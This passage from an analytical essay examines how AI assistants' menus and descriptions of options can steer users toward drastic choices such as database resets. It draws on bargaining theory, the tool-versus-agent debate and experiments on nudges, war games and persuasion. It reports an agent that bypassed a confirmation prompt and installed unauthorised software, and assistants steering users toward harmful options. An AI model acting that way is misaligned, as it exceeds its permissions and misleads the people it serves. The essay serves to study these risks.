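Adding the 20 GB option removes the assistant's power completely, and even the 30 GB option removes most of it. An accurate fallback protects the user less. A user who knows what would happen if they did nothing may gain nothing from a proposal, but won't knowingly accept one that leaves them worse off.

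That protection is weak when the fallback really is terrible. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge, the more voters will agree to spend on the new one, although the best size for a new bridge doesn't depend on the state of the old one. Similarly, a crashed website makes a developer more willing to accept a drastic fix without making that fix any better.

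### Three levers

An assistant's power over the user depends on which options it lists, how it describes the fallback and what the user can add. In the database example, suppose a repair migration would take the developer an hour. Restoring last night's backup would require eight hours of re-entering data, a reset would require 400 hours of rebuilding lost records, and leaving the mismatch alone would require ten hours of workarounds.

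If the agent lists all three fixes, the developer picks the repair. If it leaves out the repair, the developer restores the backup and wastes seven hours without knowing it. But a developer who understood the consequences of a reset would refuse it even if it were the only fix listed, because it is far worse than leaving the database as it is.

The reset becomes acceptable to the developer if the agent misdescribes it or the fallback, which is what happens if the developer picks none of the options. The agent might write that the application can't run until someone fixes the mismatch, when it runs well enough already. It might also say nothing about the fallback. Claude's question tool has a description for each option but no separate place to explain the fallback. If the agent asks "Which of these fixes do you want?", it also implies that the developer has to fix something now.

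An "Other" field helps only if the developer can think of an option to add. Someone who knows that migration histories can be repaired will type that in, but a beginner may not know to. The agent therefore has more power over developers who know less. A beginner can still ask, "Can you fix this without losing any data?" They only need to know what they want to keep, and the question may lead the agent to add the repair to the list.

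Romer and Rosenthal also find that voters can be better off if the setter may raise some tax without asking them, a result they call "seemingly perverse". This is because refusing the proposal then no longer leaves voters with no service at all. An agent could similarly improve its user's fallback by doing something small and safe before it asks. For example, if it first gets a crashed site running again in read-only mode, the developer can refuse a reset without leaving the site down.

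### Where the model fits badly

Romer and Rosenthal deliberately kept their model simple, assuming a single vote, no uncertainty, and a setter who knows what the voters want. An assistant's user can usually reject a menu and ask for another within seconds, which weakens the assistant's power considerably. But a user who doesn't suspect that a better option exists seems to have no reason to ask.

Assistants also have to guess what their users want. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020) studies a proposer who faces the same uncertainty and can offer a menu. Under many conditions, the proposer does best by offering everything between the fallback and its own favourite, because the chooser might reject a narrower menu outright. An assistant that wanted to delete 100 GB would then offer any amount up to 100 GB, and a user who preferred to delete 20 GB would choose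 that. However, the proposer offers fewer mild options when it expects the chooser to share its preferences. A menu limited to four options also can't include every amount, though a slider could.

The user may not know what they need either, and then even true information can increase the proposer's power. In *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining*, Kim, Kim and Van Weelden (2023) let the proposer investigate what would suit the chooser and share the findings. Suppose the user is equally likely to need 40 GB deleted or 20 GB of old files restored. Counting a restoration as a negative deletion, the average need is to delete 10 GB. If losses grow with the square of the error, the user will accept a deletion of up to twice the average, or 20 GB. If the assistant finds out which need is real and truthfully tells the user, the user will accept an 80 GB deletion half the time and no deletion the other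 half, so the expected deletion doubles from 20 GB to 40 GB.

The assumption that fits worst is that the chooser understands the proposal. Ali, Mihm and Siga (2026), in *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, ask what someone should do if they may be unable to judge a plan but know that a better-informed proposer picked it. In their example, each plan has a random value *x*, which averages 1. The proposer gains *x* and the chooser gains 2 − *x*, so about 86% of plans benefit both. A chooser who can't tell the plans apart should accept one drawn at random. But a proposer who can pick from *K* plans will pick the one with the highest *x*, which on average is

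1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*K*.

This is about 1.83 with three plans, and the chooser still gains on average. It rises to about 2.08 with four, and the chooser should refuse.

Having to offer two plans makes it harder for the proposer to cherry-pick. A chooser who picks blindly between the two gains on average if the proposer had no more than six to choose from. With many more plans, a short menu can be worse than a single proposal, because the proposer can include one good plan for choosers who know the difference and fill the rest of the menu with plans that benefit only itself. In the example, a blind choice becomes worthwhile only when the menu contains at least 37% of a large set of possible plans. As a rough guide, a four-option menu would meet that standard only if there were no more than about ten possible plans.

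Suspicion can also lead people to reject proposals that would benefit them. When the proposer has eight plans and the chooser has a one-in-four chance of being able to judge them, about 84% of proposals would benefit both sides, but the chooser accepts only 34%. If users came to distrust assistants' menus, they might similarly turn down good repairs.

These results assume that the proposer wants something that the chooser doesn't. An assistant may have no aim of its own, but a misleading list can still do harm, because users decide based on how the options and the fallback look to them. Suppose an assistant picks an amount between 0 and 100 GB at random and proposes deleting it. If the user knows that doing nothing means a loss of 20, they accept 40% of the proposals. Their average loss, including the times they refuse, is 16, which is still better than having no assistant. If the list makes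 doing nothing look like a loss of 50, they accept 70% of the proposals, and their average loss rises to 20.5, slightly more than if they had never asked. Given the same mistake, an assistant that wanted large deletions would cause a loss of 50 every time, so a hidden aim makes a misleading list much more harmful.

### AI that only proposes

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012), who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised a charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. He thought its staff had overlooked a safer kind of system, which he called a "tool". In his sense, a tool and an "agent" both begin by calculating which action would best achieve a goal. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool displays it, along with its likely effects and other actions that scored well, and leaves the decision to a person.

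Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can change the settings and get another. The program isn't built to get anyone to take a particular route, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to trick people, though he accepted that a tool might misread a question and rank the wrong option first. He expected even vastly more intelligent AI to work this way by default, since programmers can nearly always separate the calculation from the action.

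In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012) argued on the charity's behalf that proposing actions safely was much harder than it sounded. No program can consider every possible plan, so its suggestions depend partly on how it searches. Its reasons may also be too complicated for anyone to check. Deep Blue, the chess computer, could justify a move only by producing a search tree with billions of sequences of moves. Yudkowsky wrote that telling an AI to make suggestions without acting was "just more English" until someone could specify what the program should do.

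In the discussion below the post, Yudkowsky described a plan that frees up a large amount of storage by overwriting everyone's music collection. If the AI doesn't know that people value music, it may not mention this effect. Listing every effect wouldn't solve the problem, because any plan has too many for the user to read. The AI therefore has to know what matters to people even if it only describes plans. Otherwise, a user who wants to delete 20 GB could lose the files they care about most.

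Karnofsky replied that software developers had often overcome such difficulties by building an interface, testing it and improving it. Few people could make sense of Google Maps' calculations, but anyone can read the route. Yudkowsky thought Google Maps was too easy an example. He pointed out that the winning entry in Netflix's million-dollar contest to predict film ratings blended 107 algorithms, and that it would be much harder to work out why it recommended a film. Karnofsky guessed that its developers had good interfaces for doing so.

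Yudkowsky also admitted that he hadn't made much progress in saying precisely what people gain when a human approves an AI's suggestion. The agenda-setter model gives a partial answer. Approval shows that the person thought the plan was at least as good as the fallback, which is useful only if the AI described both accurately.

Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people wouldn't be content with tools for long, partly because human review slows the work. If review takes up half the time a task needs, even infinitely fast AI can only double the pace. Human judgment may also stop adding much. In chess matches between teams of humans and computers, people once helped a great deal by choosing among the moves programs suggested. From about 2007, Gwern writes, teams increasingly won because the human on the other side had made a mistake, sometimes just a misclick. People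 also check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it.

Gwern's other main argument is that acting makes an AI more intelligent, because it can run experiments and look for the data it most needs. *Tools want to become agents*, a 2014 post, adds that a tool asked for the best plan might recommend turning it into an agent, since it may be the most capable resource available to carry out the plan. On an option menu, this could be a suggestion to give the assistant wider access.

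### What today's agents show

In April 2023, *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* (West, 2023) still asked who had been right. Since then, the market has moved the way Gwern expected. Willison (2025) noted that the three largest AI labs had all released agents that edit files and run commands from a terminal, the last four months after the first. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, labs make their AIs more agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. Anthropic also replaced most of Claude Code's permission prompts with automated checks, which fits Gwern's point about slow human review.

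The claim that tools would be less intelligent is harder to judge. Language models acquired much of their ability by predicting text, without taking any actions. Gwern treats this as a form of learning to act, since much of the text records what people did, but this broader definition makes it harder to say what evidence would count against the claim.

Karnofsky was right that programmers can separate proposing from acting. Plan modes and permission prompts do this, though the same language model often proposes the action and carries it out once it is approved. But he imagined a tool that would show how it had scored each action. An agent's menu usually contains no scores, and the agent may have written "Reset database" without comparing it with a repair. His argument that tools have no reason to trick people also doesn't cover an assistant with a hidden aim.

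Yudkowsky's warning about descriptions has held up well, though recent accidents have had more ordinary causes than the one he imagined. Today's language models can easily explain that people value their music and data. When Grigorev lost his course data, and when a Prisma comparison wiped a live database, the missing knowledge was which systems a command would affect. An agent can often look that up before it offers the command as an option.

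## Why do drastic options get onto an assistant's list?

An agent that offers to reset a database may have found the idea in an error message, learned it from training text, or added it to fill out the list. Researchers have mostly tested what language models choose from lists that people wrote, and those tests are weaker evidence about the lists models write themselves. Most explanations of how drastic options get onto a list are therefore conjectures, though some have good indirect support.

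### Where the options may come from

When a command fails, the error message becomes part of the text that the model reads before it replies. If the message includes a destructive fix, such as the reset Prisma suggested in Bila's case, the model may copy that fix onto the menu. It may also treat this stock message as expert advice about the user's own database. The idea that models copy destructive fixes this way is a conjecture, but experiments do show that suggestions in the text a model reads can strongly influence its choices.

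Training text could have a similar effect. Programmers often tell one another to delete everything and start again, and on a development machine that can be good advice. A model that learned the advice without learning where it applies would offer a reset too readily. This is also conjecture, and outsiders would struggle to test it because they rarely know what text a model learned from.

Another conjecture is that the question format leads the model to add options. Claude's question tool requires at least two options and allows up to four. If a broken migration has only one sensible repair, the model still needs a second option, and a reset is an obvious candidate because it differs so much from a repair. A model asked for four options also has to include answers it ranks below its first choice. But it could just as easily add "leave it for now", so the format alone doesn't explain why the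 extra option would be drastic.

A user's mood could also shape the list. Someone who writes that the site is down and that they are sick of this database seems to be asking for a fast, sweeping fix. Assistants often side with users in personal conflicts, and the same habit might lead them to suggest drastic technical fixes to an angry user, though that extension is again a conjecture.

One documented incident suggests that drastic options can also get onto the list when an agent puts finishing the task ahead of what may be lost. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes a university laboratory that ran six AI agents. The main agent, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, recommended installing a new developer tool immediately. A reviewing agent objected, and the lead researcher decided against the tool. Six hours later, the researcher forwarded a social media thread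 about the same tool for discussion and asked for any insights from the day. The main agent then presented the tool as the solution to a configuration problem. The researcher replied "continué", meaning "keep talking", and the agent took this as approval to install.

The installer paused for confirmation, so the agent ran it again with a flag that skips confirmation prompts. This added 107 unauthorised components and overwrote the registry of the agent's existing skills. The agent then installed a package system-wide, tried and failed to set up a login, and attempted a command that needs administrator rights, which the system blocked. The sequence lasted about twelve minutes, until the researcher told the agent to stop.

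After each failure, the agent tried a more powerful command, and it never asked again whether it had permission. The logs show this, but not why it happened. Cuadros and Maiga point out that the agent already favoured the tool, had unrestricted access to the command line, and had instructions both to ask when uncertain and to be resourceful before asking. They don't claim that the thread alone caused the incident. The agent also acted without offering a menu. If it had listed its options after the first failure, the forced installation might well have been one of them, described as a way past a technical obstacle.

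### Caution and commitment

A model may suggest wiping a mismatched database because it treats the reset as a way to get a "clean state" and does not connect it with harm. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that language models leaned towards inaction in moral dilemmas because they showed stronger *omission bias* than people did. Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm from acting as worse than equal harm from doing nothing, so it would favour leaving the database alone. But moral dilemmas make the harm of acting obvious, and the bias may not prevent a drastic suggestion when the model does not recognise the harm.

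People also tend to put more into a failing plan because they have already invested in it, a habit called *escalation of commitment*. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, looked for it in 6,500 trials with OpenAI's o4-mini. In the basic version, the model played a finance executive who gave $10 million to one of two divisions, learned how that division had done, and then split another $20 million between the two. In the original experiment, people gave the most to a failing division when they had chosen it themselves. The model instead gave less to a failing division it had chosen ($4.65 million on average) than to one a predecessor had chosen ($5.18 million). In 500 trials as an adviser, it never supported an executive who wanted to reinvest in a failing division.

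When two copies of the model discussed the decision as equals, they stuck with the failing division in 249 of 251 trials, compared with 115 of 249 when one copy decided and the other only advised. The size of that gap needs checking, because the average allocations Barkett and colleagues report for the two groups are inconsistent with their overall average. In another variation, the model played an executive who had championed the failing division for over two decades. His stock options depended on it, his job was insecure, and he was going through a divorce and paying a child's college fees. The model gave that division 69% of a $50 million budget on average. Because the experiment applied all these pressures at once, it can't show which mattered.

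It's unclear what this implies for an agent that has spent an hour on a failing repair. It may become committed to the repair and try ever riskier versions of it, or, if it cuts its losses as readily as o4-mini did when working alone, it may suggest abandoning the repair and starting over. Cutting losses is sound when the money is already gone, but resetting a database also throws away records that still have value.

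### Models follow cues in what they read

A model's choice can also depend on how the options it is given are labelled and ordered. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, gave 59 versions of language models lists in which every option was acceptable and the labels meant nothing or didn't matter. Choices were still uneven in 743 of 1,053 tests. One version of Cohere's Command chose the label "RV" in 47 of 48 usable answers, wherever it appeared in the list. Grok 3 chose the first option all 50 times. The models as a group did not consistently favour the first option, however. They favoured it in 266 of 711 comparisons and avoided it in 211.

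Preferring one of several equally good options does no harm in itself, so Satla and Nagaraj also tested questions with right answers. GPT-4o got 39 of 50 right both before and after they changed the labels, but five answers had gone from right to wrong and five from wrong to right. The score alone would not have shown this. Some of the changes were ordinary randomness, since repeating the same prompt also changed four answers.

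*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compares agents built on 17 models with 30 people who made the same kinds of choice between pairs of products in a simulated online shop. Adding a line such as "This product is a best seller!" to one product's page moved people's choices by about 10 percentage points, and changing the order of the products moved them by 4 points. The models often responded three to ten times as strongly, and some effects exceeded 90 points. *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, 2026) reports the same broad pattern for defaults, suggestions and highlighted information in a different task. Models trained to reason at length only sometimes came closer to human levels.

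More reasoning can change how well a cue works. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) tested 3,600 agents in a simulated grocery shop, where each picked one product in each of six categories. With no cue, agents picked the target product about half the time. When the shop preselected it, 92% of choices went to it with reasoning turned off and 86% with reasoning set high. When the shop indicated that other customers preferred it, the figures were 96% and 98%. Reasoning helped agents question a preselected product, but it seems to have made them take other shoppers' preferences slightly more seriously.

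An agent buying groceries with no instructions about brands has little reason to ignore a hint like "best seller", and following it can even be sensible. There are strong reasons against choosing a destructive fix, so the shopping figures probably overstate how much a cue would sway a model toward one. But models also follow cues when a better answer is visible. In another of Satla and Nagaraj's experiments, models had to find their way to the highest reward on a map. Misleading directions cut Command A's success rate by about 19 percentage points and GPT-4.1-mini's by about 14, even though the whole map and all the rewards were visible.

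The size of a cue's effect can depend on a few words. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, tested seven models on two games, with reasoning turned off in the GPT models. In one game, four players each take between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared stock, which shrinks in value as they take more. In the other, they each contribute up to 30 tokens towards a common goal. The researchers prefilled a number and varied the sentence that introduced it. The middle columns of the table show how much prefilling a number raised its probability, averaged over models and numbers. The last column shows how likely GPT-5.4 was to take 26 tokens, a number that no sensible strategy recommends, when 26 was prefilled.

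| How the sentence introduced the number | Gain, taking game | Gain, contributing game | GPT-5.4 takes 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preselected, and you can change it | 53 points | 41 points | 27% |
| Prefilled, and you may keep it or choose another | 70 points | 43 points | 88% |
| Shown by default, select whatever you prefer | 42 points | 15 points | 50% |
| The system suggests it, choose your preferred number | 70 points | 32 points | 38% |

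The last column is hard to predict from the first. On average, only the reminder to select whatever number the model preferred weakened the default's pull in both games. The pull was also weaker when models chose from three numbers rather than 31, which is mildly reassuring for menus of two to four options.

This matters when a model turns a web page or a tool's output into a list for a user. The page's author decided what to put first and what to preselect, perhaps to sell something or because most readers work on a development copy. Those decisions may sway the model towards the same option. The model then writes a new list, with its own choice first and labelled as recommended. The user sees the assistant's recommendation and can't tell that a preselected box on someone else's page helped to produce it.

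Even a moderate influence on a model can affect many people. As an invented example, suppose that a line in an error message raises the share of menus on which the model recommends a reset from 10% to 30%, and that developers choose a reset 60% of the time when the model recommends it and 10% of the time otherwise. Out of 1,000 developers, the number choosing a reset would rise from 150 to 250, and the extra 100 might never have read the error message. The experiments, however, measure what models choose rather than what they list. A model might list the reset whatever the message said, in which case the wording would affect only the reset's position and label.

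### Crisis simulations

Grocery choices reveal little about how models treat severe options. The main evidence comes from simulated wars, in which researchers give a model a list of actions ranging from talks to nuclear attack. In most of these studies, the model plays a national leader and picks an action itself, so the results show what it leans toward when it decides, not what a person would do with its advice.

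An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024), tested five models that are now long out of date, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. In each simulation, copies of one model ran eight countries for 14 days, choosing from a fixed list of 27 actions. All five models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, and none reduced tensions over the course of a simulation. GPT-4-Base escalated the most, and once justified a full nuclear attack with the words "I just want to have peace in the world." It was the only one of the five that hadn't been trained with human ratings to give better answers.

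This result fits the conjecture that drastic suggestions come partly from training text, since a base model is closest to that text. It also suggests that later training can weaken the tendency. But GPT-4-Base had never learned to follow instructions properly, so some of its attacks may have been closer to random output than to a preference for war.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, asked whether ordinary users could reduce the problem. They reran the peaceful starting scenario with Mistral-7B, a small model that had little safety training. They scored each action for escalation, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation, and averaged the results over ten runs of each version.

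One change was to lower the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. Reducing it from 1 to 0.01 cut the average score from 6.37 to 3.33. Another was to have the model write private notes before it acted. The score fell to 4.61 when the notes were about balancing its objectives against the risk of provoking others, and to 2.76 when they were about how to de-escalate. A short summary of research on escalation made little difference. With the de-escalation notes, the number of nuclear actions across the ten runs fell from about six to none, but that drop is weaker evidence than the average score because one attack can provoke another within a run.

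Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They tested only one small model, which can't settle the question, and didn't measure whether the calmer countries still achieved their aims. Every version also escalated to some extent. The temperature result is relevant to option menus because it implies that some drastic choices were unlikely answers selected by chance. A model that has to supply a fourth option may produce the same unlikely answers. Based on the notes, an easy thing to try is having the model write down the mildest adequate fix before it writes the list.

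Newer models can still choose extreme actions. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each model played 14 times, counting both sides when it faced a copy of itself. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. It had 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. These were described without numbers, so the model had to judge their severity from the wording alone.

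| Share of its games in which the model... | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| reached threats of strategic nuclear attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The last row makes GPT-5.2 look worse than it was. Both of its all-out wars happened because the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more severe one to represent accidents. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, on the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games. That is higher than any figure in the top row because it counts a game if either side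 used the weapons.

Putting mild options on a list doesn't ensure that a model will favour them. In King's College London's *Shall we play a game*, the list included eight concessions, from a minimal one to surrender, and no model picked any of them in 21 games. The most accommodating action that any model chose was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. Escalation often failed to work, with opponents de-escalating only 25% of the time after a model used tactical nuclear weapons.

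GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. This is the simulations' closest parallel to the conjecture about urgent users, but it is a loose one. In a game that ends on turn 15, a losing player has no later turn on which to recover, so a gamble can make sense. An urgent tone from a user doesn't change what a reset would destroy. Payne also cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he couldn't fully separate their effect from that of other scenario details.

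The design of the games encouraged the models to play to win. Each model faced a rival, every game produced a winner, and conceding ground meant falling behind. Nobody died when a model chose badly, and the models may have treated the crisis as only a game. Human players can also be reckless in games, but Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that found models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

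How a question is framed also strongly affects whether a model will consider a drastic option. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. When the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game, with pressure levels from 0 to 10, all nine models took part. The word "reset" similarly makes wiping a database sound like a technical setting, so a model may list it more readily than "destroy all customer records."

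### Software that drafts plans for officers

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three trials of software that writes lists of options for people to choose from. In the trials, called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), companies built planning tools and the Air Force compared them with military staff. The task in the second trial was to match aircraft and weapons to targets. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the tools produced ten in about eight seconds. The tools were therefore about 400 times as fast per plan.

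Some of the AI plans wouldn't have worked. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. The Air Force's own account is more favourable. Henley, in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*, writes that the tools were about as accurate as people after only two weeks of development, and that one correction to an algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Both accounts can be true, because the human plans also contained errors.

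In the third trial, people took about 19 minutes to produce plans for more varied problems, and 48% of their plans were workable, according to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The tools were up to 90% faster, and 97% of the best tool's plans were workable. But Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) reports that the organisers deliberately put the officers under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. The company behind the best tool had also reworked all the briefing material into a form its software could read. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

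The difference between 70% and 97% matters more for a list than for a single plan. If errors are independent, a list of four plans has a 24% chance of containing only workable ones at the lower rate and an 89% chance at the higher rate. The DASH results therefore suggest that a tool with well-prepared data can offer more options without adding bad ones.

AI tools can also produce more plans than a commander can read. In the second trial, two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. Someone or some program has to cut these to a handful, and that choice determines whether the most forceful plan reaches the commander. The Air Force's percentages are little help in making the cut, because a workable plan can still use far more force than the problem calls for. In a follow-up trial in May 2026, the Air Force linked several companies'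 tools so that one program's output fed the next. Ohlund told reporters that he wanted computers to consider every possible effect so that staff could present commanders with the best "menu of decisions", according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*.

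## How far can an assistant steer someone who makes the final choice?

Even when an assistant strongly favours a drastic option, the user still has to choose it. Since 2024, several experiments have tested how much that final choice protects users. In most of them, researchers gave an assistant a reason to favour certain options, let people talk to it, and recorded their choices.

### Choosing a book

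The clearest results come from two experiments in early 2026 by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. Both were preregistered, meaning the researchers published their predictions and methods before collecting data. The 2,012 participants, all regular e-book readers in the United States, browsed a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles and picked one to receive. The software marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so without any promotion about 20% of people should have picked a sponsored book.

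One group used an ordinary search page with sponsored titles at the top. The other four groups told a chat assistant what they wanted, and it showed its suggestions in a row they could swipe through. The assistant ran on one of five leading models. The last column of the table shows how many of the books participants named as promoted were actually sponsored, averaged across participants. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

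| Form of promotion | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, plus a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant with instructions to persuade subtly and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

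Chatting instead of searching made little difference by itself. Telling the assistant to persuade people raised the share who chose a sponsored book by 34 percentage points over the neutral assistant. If the persuasion put nobody off sponsored books, it redirected nearly half of the people who would otherwise have chosen something else. The five models did not differ significantly.

The persuading assistants praised sponsored books almost every time and spent about 67 more words on them than on the others. They seldom made false claims. The way an assistant treated the competing books predicted success better than praise did. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the assistant attached caveats to the alternatives or described them flatly. These are only correlations, because the models picked their own tactics in each conversation. Some users may have prompted those tactics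 and also been more likely to choose a sponsored book anyway.

An agent could unintentionally treat a repair migration the same way by warning that it "may fail if the history is badly out of step" but giving no warning about the reset.

### Labels and noticing

"Sponsored" labels had surprisingly little effect. Of the participants who saw the labels and read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of those who saw no labels. That difference could be due to chance, since the margins of error suggest a true effect anywhere from no reduction to a reduction of about 12 points. The comparison is also weak because the unlabelled group took part in the first experiment, in January, and the labelled group in the second, in February.

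Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the label but didn't connect it with the assistant's arguments. The assistant argued for sponsored books in nearly the same way with or without labels, so a participant who saw a book marked "Sponsored" still read a longer, warmer description of it than of its rival.

Most people didn't notice the steering. Without a warning, only 22% of those who talked to the persuading assistant reported any bias, and only 15% did when the assistant hid its intent. The few who noticed were usually right about which books it had promoted.

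Noticing the steering may not help much. In an earlier study, *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), people made a hypothetical choice between two products after talking to a shopping assistant built on GPT-4. The researchers told the assistant to steer them towards one product without lying, and varied which one. About 36% of participants would have switched if the assistant had favoured the other product. The steering also worked on the 61% who noticed it, though somewhat less than on the 39% who didn't.

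The 36% figure comes from comparing two opposite pushes, as the organ donation experiment compared two opposite defaults. If both pushes were equally strong, each moved about 18% of people away from what they would have chosen after a neutral conversation. That is roughly half the effect in the book experiments, but the studies differ too much to conclude that newer models are twice as persuasive. People may also have noticed the steering more often because one-sidedness is easier to spot when there are only two products.

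### Harmful options and hidden aims

A sponsored book is usually about as good as any other, so the book experiments can't show whether people would follow an assistant towards something bad for them. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 233 participants, using imaginary decisions about either money or emotional problems. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases included products that didn't exist and products that would make the buyer dependent on them. The harmful responses to emotional problems included withdrawing and blaming oneself.

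Participants rated the options before and after talking to an assistant. When the assistant had a hidden aim, they moved to a harmful option in 61% of the financial cases and 42% of the emotional ones. When a neutral assistant was trying to help them, they did so in 28% of the financial cases (36% according to the paper's abstract) and 13% of the emotional ones. Teaching the assistant established psychological tactics barely changed the results, so a hidden aim seems to have been enough to steer people. Most participants still found the steering assistants helpful.

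The figures for the neutral assistant are also worrying but hard to interpret. Three of the four options were harmful, so someone who changed their mind at random would usually switch to a harmful one. The study also had no group that decided without an assistant, so it can't show whether the neutral assistant made choices better or worse overall.

A hidden aim can influence an assistant's advice without reaching it as an open instruction to deceive. In *Same Dangerous Objective, Opposite Advice*, Li (2026) gave an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the aim of getting a user to choose a target option in 25 fictional decisions. The July 2026 experiment involved no people, so it measured only what the model advised. When the model saw the whole aim, including permission to deceive, it recommended against the target more often than for it. In another version, earlier calls to the same model removed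 the deceptive methods from the aim and passed on only the preference. The model that answered the user then leaned towards the target, although more than half of its replies still recommended neither option.

Li can't say why the advice reversed, because the two versions differed in several ways. One explanation is that the model resisted the instruction because it was openly manipulative. If an agent picked up a preference for a reset from an error message, there would be no such instruction to resist.

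### Steering by questions

An assistant can narrow the options before it lists any. In an article for Bocconi University, the economist Martino Banchio gives the example of someone who asks an assistant to recommend a restaurant. The assistant asks whether they prefer meat or fish, then whether they want somewhere elegant or informal. The questions are reasonable, but the user ends up feeling that the assistant chose the restaurant.

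In *Controlling the Conversation*, Banchio, Liu and Perlroth (2026) treat each question an assistant asks as a way of dividing the remaining options into groups. The user doesn't yet know what each option is worth, but can tell how good each group is on average and picks the best one. The assistant then divides that group, and so on until one option is left. The researchers didn't test this mathematical model on people.

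In the database example, a harmless-looking question can rule out the best fix. Suppose each option takes the developer as many hours as before, and the agent asks, "Do you want to work from the migration files, or leave them as they are?"

| Answer | Options in the group | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Work from the migration files | Repair (1 hour), reset (400 hours) | 200.5 hours |
| Leave them as they are | Backup (8 hours), do nothing (10 hours) | 9 hours |

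The developer picks the second group and then the backup. The repair would have saved seven hours, but it was in the same group as the reset.

Banchio and colleagues prove that this kind of questioning can never lead a user to an option worse than the average of the whole set. An assistant that knows the user's preferences can get the user to choose any other option by asking, "Do you want this, or something else?" In the example, the four options would set the developer back about 105 hours on average. The assistant can therefore steer the developer to the repair, the backup or doing nothing, but not to the reset.

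Without the reset, the options would take an average of about 6 hours of the developer's time, and only the repair would take less, so the assistant couldn't steer the developer. The developer never chooses the reset, but its presence makes "something else" look much worse, which lets the assistant persuade the developer to choose the backup. The decoy effect works differently because it depends on how people compare options they can see.

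The result depends heavily on users judging a group of options by its average. A developer who knows that repair migrations exist would judge the first group by its best option and choose that group. As with the "Other" field, the assistant can steer a beginner more easily.

Hiding options gives the assistant far more power than grouping them. If users take its suggestions at face value and won't leave, its best strategy is to show only the option it prefers, which could be the reset. But if users have a worthwhile alternative elsewhere and the assistant doesn't know how good it is, the assistant no longer gains by hiding options, because users may leave. A developer who is willing to close the chat and ask a colleague therefore has some protection even if they never do so.

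Real assistants also have to guess what users want. If an assistant always recommends its favourite first, the user may refuse it, and the assistant's second choice may then look worse than the average of what remains. Banchio and colleagues show that the assistant can do better by randomly varying its first recommendation. With *n* options, this guarantees an average result of more than 1/(*n* − 1) of the best it could have steered the user to, which is more than a third with four options. A user who asked the same question twice might then get different suggestions, which would make the steering harder to spot.

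### When only the list changes

In most of these experiments, the assistant argued for an option as well as listing it. To isolate the effect of the list, researchers would have to keep the descriptions the same and change only the order, the "recommended" label, the number of options or the presence of an extreme one. No published experiments seem to do this for the number of options or for an extreme option when an AI supplies the list.

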